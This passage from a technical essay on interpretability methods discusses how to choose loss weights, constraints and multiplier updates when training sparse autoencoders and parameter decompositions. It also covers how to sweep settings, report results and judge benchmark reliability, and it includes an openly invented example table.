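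The choice of tolerance still has to be justified. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest estimating how much interference inactive mechanisms cause and keeping the reconstruction losses no larger than that. They offer the estimate as a guide to choosing weights, but it could also serve as $\varepsilon$. A tolerance can be reused in a new case only if its units carry over. *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021) used GECO with a threshold of $-61{,}000$ on one image dataset and $-4{,}500$ on another.

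Pruning experiments show how hard it can be to reach a target by adjusting a penalty weight. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with gates that can switch off parts of the network. When they used a penalty, more than 80% of the gates stayed active as the penalty weight rose through several orders of magnitude, and then the share dropped suddenly below 40%. When they instead constrained the share of active gates, the results were close to the targets. On ImageNet, targets of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% gave 90.4%, 70.8%, 50.2% and 30.3%.

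Here training minimises the prediction error subject to a constraint on sparsity, which is the reverse of the SAE problem above. This makes it safe to start at $\mu = 0$, because the network then begins by learning its task.

Ramirez and colleagues measured an overhead of only 1.6% per run for training with a sparsity constraint. In a replication of one of the pruning experiments, searching over penalty weights took seven full training runs to reach a density of 50%.

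### When the constraint fails

If no available code has an error as low as $\varepsilon$, the multiplier keeps growing. Suppose noise keeps $R$ at 0.15 or above in the example, while $\varepsilon$ remains 0.125. Every update then adds at least 0.1 to $\mu$, so the relative weight on sparsity shrinks towards zero and the code becomes as dense as the SAE allows. A fixed weight gives no warning of this problem, but Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that keeps growing is a useful sign that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

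A loose tolerance causes the opposite problem. If $\varepsilon$ is at least as large as the empty code's error, the empty code is the best solution. Even the best tolerance doesn't guarantee the right features, since feature absorption can lower the sparsity loss without raising the error.

A non-convex front causes a subtler failure. In the example with solutions A to D, solution D had $R = 0.6$ and $S = 0.9$, and no weight could select it. Under the constraint $R \le 0.6$, D is the best solution, because A and B are less sparse and C, the empty code, has an error of 1. But the multiplier update may still fail to find it. C minimises the Lagrangian when $\mu$ is below about 1.56, and B does at somewhat larger values. C violates the constraint, so $\mu$ rises, and B more than satisfies it, so $\mu$ falls. Training that always minimised the Lagrangian would therefore alternate between B and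 C.

Penalising the squared excess of $R$ over $\varepsilon$ solves this. With a weight of 10 on that square and $\mu = 0$, C has a loss of $10 \times 0.4^2 = 1.6$, B has 1.4 and D has 0.9. The augmented Lagrangian method, which Hestenes and Powell proposed in 1969, combines this penalty with a multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate the problem by minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. Every fixed weight leads to an endpoint of that range, and the plain multiplier update doesn't converge. A damped update found the right answer at every tolerance they tested.

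Damping also helps with overshoot. With $\eta = 20$ instead of 4, the multiplier in the single-latent example goes from 0 to 7.5, 5.2, 3.1, 1.6 and 2.9, and never settles. In larger networks, violations accumulate in the multiplier, so they still affect training after the model has met its target. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the constraint holds. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) compared update rules at targets that left between 10% and 70% of the network active. Plain gradient ascent and momentum overshot. Resets reached the targets with little overshoot, as did a PI controller, which also responds to the latest change in the violation.

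Resetting the multiplier to zero would be dangerous for an SAE with a constraint on reconstruction, because sparsity would be the only loss term left whenever the reconstruction met the constraint. A lower limit on the multiplier is safer. *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference* uses one to keep the weight on reconstruction at 1 or more.

### Constraints and controllers in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have used constraints mainly to find small sets of inputs or neurons. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) looks for the fewest input tokens that keep a model's output close to the original, and *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) does the same for image patches, with an explicit margin on the KL divergence. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) looks for the fewest neurons that can change which of two words a model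 rates as more likely. All three handle the constraint with a Lagrangian.

Existing controllers for SAEs act on sparsity. *SynthSAEBench* adjusts $\lambda$ during training until L0 reaches a target, and makes smaller adjustments when L0 is already moving toward it. Training SAEs to the same L0 makes comparisons between them fairer. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), eight types of SAE at their default settings had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808, so differences between them could have come from sparsity alone. But a controller that targets L0 doesn't prevent reconstruction from getting worse.

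Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's automatic search for the correct L0 can easily overshoot or oscillate, because it changes L0 every 100 steps but the decoder similarity it tries to minimise takes many steps to respond. They recommend starting with L0 too high and lowering it slowly.

### Which remedies have a direct comparison

Rezende and Viola compared a plain VAE objective, a hand-annealed KL weight and GECO on several image datasets, in a rare test of a schedule against a constraint. They mostly discuss the plain objective, which reconstructed images more accurately than necessary and so had a KL term that was sometimes orders of magnitude larger. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they set GECO's tolerance to the plain objective's reconstruction error, and GECO reached the same error with a lower KL term.

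The evidence for using constraints instead of fixed weights comes from other kinds of training. Ramirez and colleagues tested a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights hit that target, but 15 of 20 multiplier step sizes did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

SAEs and parameter decomposition lack such comparisons. Karvonen and colleagues compared p-annealing with a constant L1 penalty, but tested a constant low $p$ only in their initial experiments. The VPD runs that Bushnaq and colleagues list vary the seed, the number of subcomponents and the adversarial term, but none omits the faithfulness warm-up or keeps $p$ fixed, so we don't know how much the warm-up or the change in $p$ contributes. A useful first experiment would train one SAE design in three ways, with a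 fixed weight, with a warm-up and with a reconstruction constraint, then compare dead latents and recovered features at the same final error.

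## How to sweep the weights and report the results

Until someone runs such a comparison, a researcher with a new network has to try several weights. They should first find which weights give a working description at all, and then which of those gives the best description.

### Start from the trivial solutions

The first step needs no training. The researcher lists the trivial solution to each loss term and picks a measurement that would expose it.

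| Trivial solution | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Empty code (SAE, transcoder) | Share of variance left unexplained | Close to 100% |
| Copy of the coordinates (SAE) | L0 against the number of coordinates | About equal |
| Shrunken code, enlarged decoder | Length of the decoder directions | Grows while L0 stays the same |
| Whole network in one component (APD) | Rank of the active components | As high as the network's |
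| Importance 1 everywhere (SPD, VPD) | L0 against the rank of the matrix | About equal or higher |
| Importance 0 everywhere (SPD, VPD) | Output error with importances as masks | As high as with the matrix set to zero |
| Everything in the remainder $\Delta$ (VPD) | Output error with all subcomponents but no $\Delta$ | High |

The comparison with rank comes from VPD's training recipe, in which Bushnaq and colleagues say that L0 should be well below the rank for the decomposition to simplify anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, includes a similar reference in its charts, a principal component analysis, which reconstructs perfectly but has an L0 about equal to the number of coordinates.

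Trivial solutions also help to set the range of the sweep, because their losses are easy to calculate. An empty SAE code has a loss equal to the variance $V$ at every weight. A pilot run with error $R$ and sparsity loss $S$ has a lower total loss only if $\lambda$ is below $(V-R)/S$. For solution B in the earlier example, this limit is $0.9/1.4 \approx 0.643$, so there is little point in training many SAEs at weights far above it.

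A similar calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives a rough lower end for VPD's importance weight. An exact split of the language model's 24 matrices takes at most 18,432 rank-one pieces. If every importance is 1, the reconstruction errors are zero. A batch has 32,768 positions, so each piece adds about $1 + 0.5 \times 15 = 8.5$ to the combined minimality loss, for a total of about 157,000. The trained decomposition had a combined minimality loss of 1,102 and weighted reconstruction errors of 0.41. Its total loss is lower than the exact split's only if the importance weight is above about $2.6\times10^{-6}$. The weight in the published run was 76 times higher. The true limit is probably lower, since training at a smaller weight would produce a decomposition with less error.

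### Fix the scale and vary the rest by factors

Only the ratios between weights matter, so one weight can stay fixed, and the enabling term's weight is the natural choice. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues usually keep both reconstruction weights at 0.5 and tune the others relative to them.

The activations also need a fixed scale. Doubling them all quadruples the squared error and doubles the L1 penalty, but leaves L0 unchanged. To get the same code, the researcher would have to double an L1 weight or quadruple an L0 weight. Karvonen and colleagues therefore rescale activations to a mean squared length of 1 before training, which makes settings carry over better between layers and models.

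The remaining weights should increase by a constant factor, because useful values can differ by orders of magnitude. Nine weights from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, each about 3.2 times the last, cover the range evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the weights instead increased by a constant amount, eight of the nine would be above $10^{-3}$. Plascencia increased the weights by a factor of about three at each step, and defined recovery and merging before the runs so the results could not influence the criteria.

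VPD's recipe gives an order for the work. The importance weight, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate usually need the most tuning. The other settings are easier:

- The $\Delta$ weight can rise by factors of 10 until the subcomponents reproduce the output without $\Delta$. Overshooting does little harm unless it is extreme.
- The number of subcomponents should be larger than the number the network needs, but within about a factor of two of it. An exploratory run shows how many are in use.
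- The frequency weight can start at half the importance weight.

### Use a grid where two weights interact

The frequency and importance weights can't be tuned separately, because both make the decomposition sparser. If a subcomponent is important at $s$ positions in a batch, the two terms together add an average of

$$\beta_3 + \beta_4\log_2(1+s)$$

per position, before dividing by the batch size. Here $\beta_3$ is the importance weight and $\beta_4$ the frequency weight. With VPD's values and $s = 1{,}000$, this is $0.0002 + 0.0001 \times 9.97 \approx 0.0012$. Doubling the importance weight raises it by 17%, whereas doubling the frequency weight raises it by 83%.

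Bushnaq and colleagues advise lowering the importance weight if a higher frequency weight makes the decomposition too sparse. By the formula, for a subcomponent with $s = 1{,}000$, halving the importance weight offsets only a 10% increase in the frequency weight, and setting it to zero offsets only a 20% increase.

A two-dimensional grid avoids the confusion, especially if one axis is the overall strength of the two weights and the other is their ratio. With five strengths and three ratios, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the grid takes 15 runs per seed. Comparing runs with similar L0 but different ratios then shows whether the frequency term is separating unrelated circuits or only removing subcomponents.

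### Repeat runs, then narrow down the boundary

One run per weight isn't enough to rank similar settings. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. On many of the scores, including one-latent probing, a different variant scored best with each seed. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

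The number of seeds matters even more for detecting occasional collapses. If none of $n$ independent runs collapses, the 95% upper bound on the collapse rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Plascencia uses this bound for outcomes that never occurred. It is 13.9% for 20 runs, 45% for five and 63% for three. Three or five seeds can show roughly how much a score varies, but they can't show that a weight is safe from collapse. *SynthSAEBench* uses five seeds at each L0.

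If the runs work at a weight of 0.3 and collapse at 1, the next weight to try is their geometric mean, about 0.55. After three such steps, the top of the remaining interval is only 16% above the bottom. Extra seeds and runs that start from the solutions on either side are most useful in this interval, because they help to distinguish a change in the best solution from a training failure. For SAEs, it can matter which side a run starts from, because starting with too low an L0 left lasting errors in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments.

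### What to report

A reader should be able to recompute the loss at any other weight and see how often training failed. This requires the following for every setting:

- **Each loss term without its weight**, along with the weights and how the terms are normalised.
- **The achieved L0**, since an SAE trained with a penalty can miss its target, and the activation level above which a unit counts as active.
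- **The number of dead units and the rule for counting them.** For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found many tiny, meaningless importances, so they prefer to plot each subcomponent's average importance on a logarithmic scale. This usually shows a sharp gap between live and dead ones.
- **The number of collapsed runs**, separately from the averages. Errors of 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 1.00 have a mean of 0.29, which describes none of the five runs.
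- **The spread over training seeds.**
- **At least one measure that training did not optimise.**

The last item is needed because a poor solution can have low values for every term in the loss, as with the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Choosing the best of 50 runs by one score also mildly optimises that score, so a second measure not used in the selection is worth keeping.

### Why the total loss is not enough

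The final values from VPD's main run show how little we can learn from a total loss. The two minimality terms share a row because the training code computes them together.

| Term | Final value | Weight | Weighted value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of $\Delta$ | $2.40\times10^{-6}$ | $10^7$ | 24.0 | 97.5% |
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.573 | 0.5 | 0.287 | 1.2% |
| Importance and frequency minimality | 1,102 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.220 | 0.9% |
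| Random-mask reconstruction | 0.242 | 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.5% |

The reported total is 24.62. Tripling the adversarial error would make the decomposition much worse but raise the total by only 2.3%, the same as a 2.4% increase in the size of $\Delta$. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest total loss would therefore, in practice, select for a small $\Delta$.

Yet Bushnaq and colleagues say that the $\Delta$ weight isn't very sensitive. A term's influence on the solution depends on how the term changes with the parameters, not on its share of the loss. For example, an unavoidable error of $2.4\times10^{-6}$ would add 24 to every solution's loss, which wouldn't change how the solutions rank.

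Something like this may have happened here. At a true minimum, any gain on one term has to cost as much on the others. Shrinking $\Delta$ by 1% would lower its term by about 0.48, so the other terms would have to rise from 0.63 to about 1.11. That is hard to believe for such a tiny change to the weights. More likely, noise in the training steps kept $\Delta$ from shrinking further. (This argument is an inference from the published values.)

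### Equal weights and equal L0

Comparing two methods at the same weight is meaningless unless their terms have the same units. For example, Wright and Sharkey's weight of 0.002 would be 1.02 if they had summed the squared error over the 512 coordinates instead of averaging it. Even with the same units, an L1 weight and an L0 weight multiply different quantities.

Comparing at equal L0 is better but still has problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that when L0 is below the true number of active features, an SAE that mixes features can reconstruct better than the correct one. Two SAEs with the same L0 can also have very different numbers of live latents.

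L0 may not count comparable units in different kinds of method, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues used three definitions of sparsity when they compared VPD with transcoders. In their language model, a per-layer transcoder latent has one input and one output direction of 768 numbers each, or 1,536 parameters. A VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix has $768 + 3{,}072 = 3{,}840$ parameters. VPD also splits two matrices per MLP, so at an L0 of 16 per matrix it uses 122,880 active parameters, while a transcoder with an L0 of 16 uses 24,576. By this rough calculation, equal L0 gives VPD five times as many active parameters.

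The safest comparison is between whole curves, with each method trained at several weights on the same data for the same time. If one method has an error of 0.20 at an L0 of 44 and another has an error of 0.22 at an L0 of 36, neither is better on both measures. Further runs of each method would show which has the lower error at an L0 of 40.

### Checks for parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using the few known mechanisms, rather than a full recovery score, to help choose SPD's weights. For example, each vocabulary entry in a language model's embedding matrix should have its own mechanism. If no mechanism is known, the researcher can insert one, such as an identity matrix between two layers, and check that the decomposition returns it as a single high-rank component.

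This is a good test because none of the loss terms measures it, but passing it doesn't prove that the weight suits the rest of the network. In the earlier one-subcomponent example, the highest workable minimality weight is proportional to the square of the subcomponent's effect, so a mechanism with a tenth of the inserted matrix's effect would need a weight 100 times smaller.

The researchers also check that some importances reach 1 on most inputs. If this doesn't happen, the minimality weight is probably too high. They also want the loss in performance to be negligible, and the reconstruction errors to be no larger than interference between mechanisms could explain.

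SPD's heuristics mostly detect a minimality weight that is too high. VPD's recipe also compares L0 with rank to detect a weight that is too low. Its main measure is the error under a new adversary whose masks are the same across the batch, which is a stricter test than the average error it replaces. As a rule of thumb, the number of attack steps times the adversary's learning rate should be about 2, so a longer attack uses smaller steps.

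The error with importances used as masks is a useful extra measure, but only if training doesn't include it, for the reason given earlier.

### What the SAE benchmarks ask for

Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, along with directly comparable baselines. Many of their scores depend strongly on L0, so a new method could appear better just because its SAEs were denser or sparser. They trained their own SAEs at six target L0 values from 20 to 640 and kept everything else fixed, including the order of the data.

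They call the curve of reconstruction against sparsity necessary but not sufficient. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures despite reconstructing worse than TopK and BatchTopK. *SynthSAEBench* found the same pattern on data with known features. It also found the reverse in SAEs that choose their latents one at a time by matching pursuit, which reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly.

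Karvonen and colleagues don't combine their scores into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. The best L0 also differs between tasks. Lower values often help human interpretability, and higher ones reduce feature absorption. An L0 of 50–150 is a reasonable compromise.

The SAEBench guide asks for a range of sparsities but not repeated training seeds. SAEBench's automated interpretability test samples only latents that aren't dead, so an SAE could score well with most of its dictionary unused. A report therefore also needs to include the spread over seeds and the number of dead latents.

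Chanin measured how much the scores vary when the same SAE goes through the same test five times with different seeds. From this variation he calculated the smallest difference between two single scores that is reliable at the 95% level:

| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 |
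| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.083 |

These thresholds account only for randomness in testing, and differences between training seeds add further variation. Chanin considers sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, the most reliable of the tests.

He advises against using spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, two metrics that delete latents and measure the effect on classifiers. At some settings, both scores fell as the SAE trained. On synthetic data, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones.

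A reliable test can still be too easy. With 16 latents, probes for single features on the synthetic data were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also cites *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* for the finding that random-feature baselines match trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. A random baseline would show how much of a score is due to training.

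### Reading a small sweep

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe an SAE with an L1 penalty, trained from five seeds at each weight on activations with a variance of 1. $R$ is the squared error and $S$ is the unweighted L1 penalty. All columns except the last exclude collapsed runs, unless every run at that weight collapsed. The probe column gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over seeds.

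| $\lambda$ | $R$ | $S$ | $R + \lambda S$ | L0 | Dead latents | Probe accuracy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.060 | 410 | 1% | 0.771 ± 0.003 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.134 | 180 | 2% | 0.796 ± 0.003 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0.310 | 70 | 6% | 0.799 ± 0.004 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.690 | 24 | 31% | 0.742 ± 0.012 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.1 | 0.985 | 15 | 58% | 0.701 | 4 of 5 |
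| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 100% | none | 5 of 5 |

At $\lambda = 0.01$, the SAE has the lowest error and the lowest total loss in the table. The total is low mainly because the weight is low, so it can't be compared with the totals in other rows. With 410 active latents, the code is dense, and the probes do worse than in the next two rows.

At 0.03, the error is still small and L0 has more than halved. Probe accuracy has risen by 0.025, far more than the spread across seeds.

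Probe accuracy is another 0.003 higher at 0.1 than at 0.03, but this difference is within the spread, so it is no reason to prefer either weight. Someone who wants to read individual codes might choose 0.1 for its 70 active latents, while 0.03 would be the choice if accurate reconstructions are needed.

At a weight of 0.3, four runs work and one collapses. The collapsed run has a loss of 1, while the others average 0.69, so its training missed a better solution. Almost a third of the latents are dead even in the runs that worked. An auxiliary loss or a warm-up might help with both problems, and it would be premature to call 0.3 too high before trying them.

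We added the weight 0.55 to narrow down the boundary. Its one surviving run has a loss of 0.985, slightly below the empty code's 1, so the four collapsed runs again missed a better solution. The empty code has a lower loss than this solution once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.62/1.1 \approx 0.564$. Starting new runs at 0.55 from the solutions found at 0.3 would show whether more of them can survive. The probe score has no standard deviation because only one run survived.

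At a weight of 1, every run collapses, but this time the sweep gives no evidence that training is the cause. The solution found at 0.55 would have a loss of $0.38 + 1.1 = 1.48$ at this weight, and every other working solution in the table would have a higher loss. The total loss is only 0.015 higher than in the previous row, although the SAE no longer describes anything.
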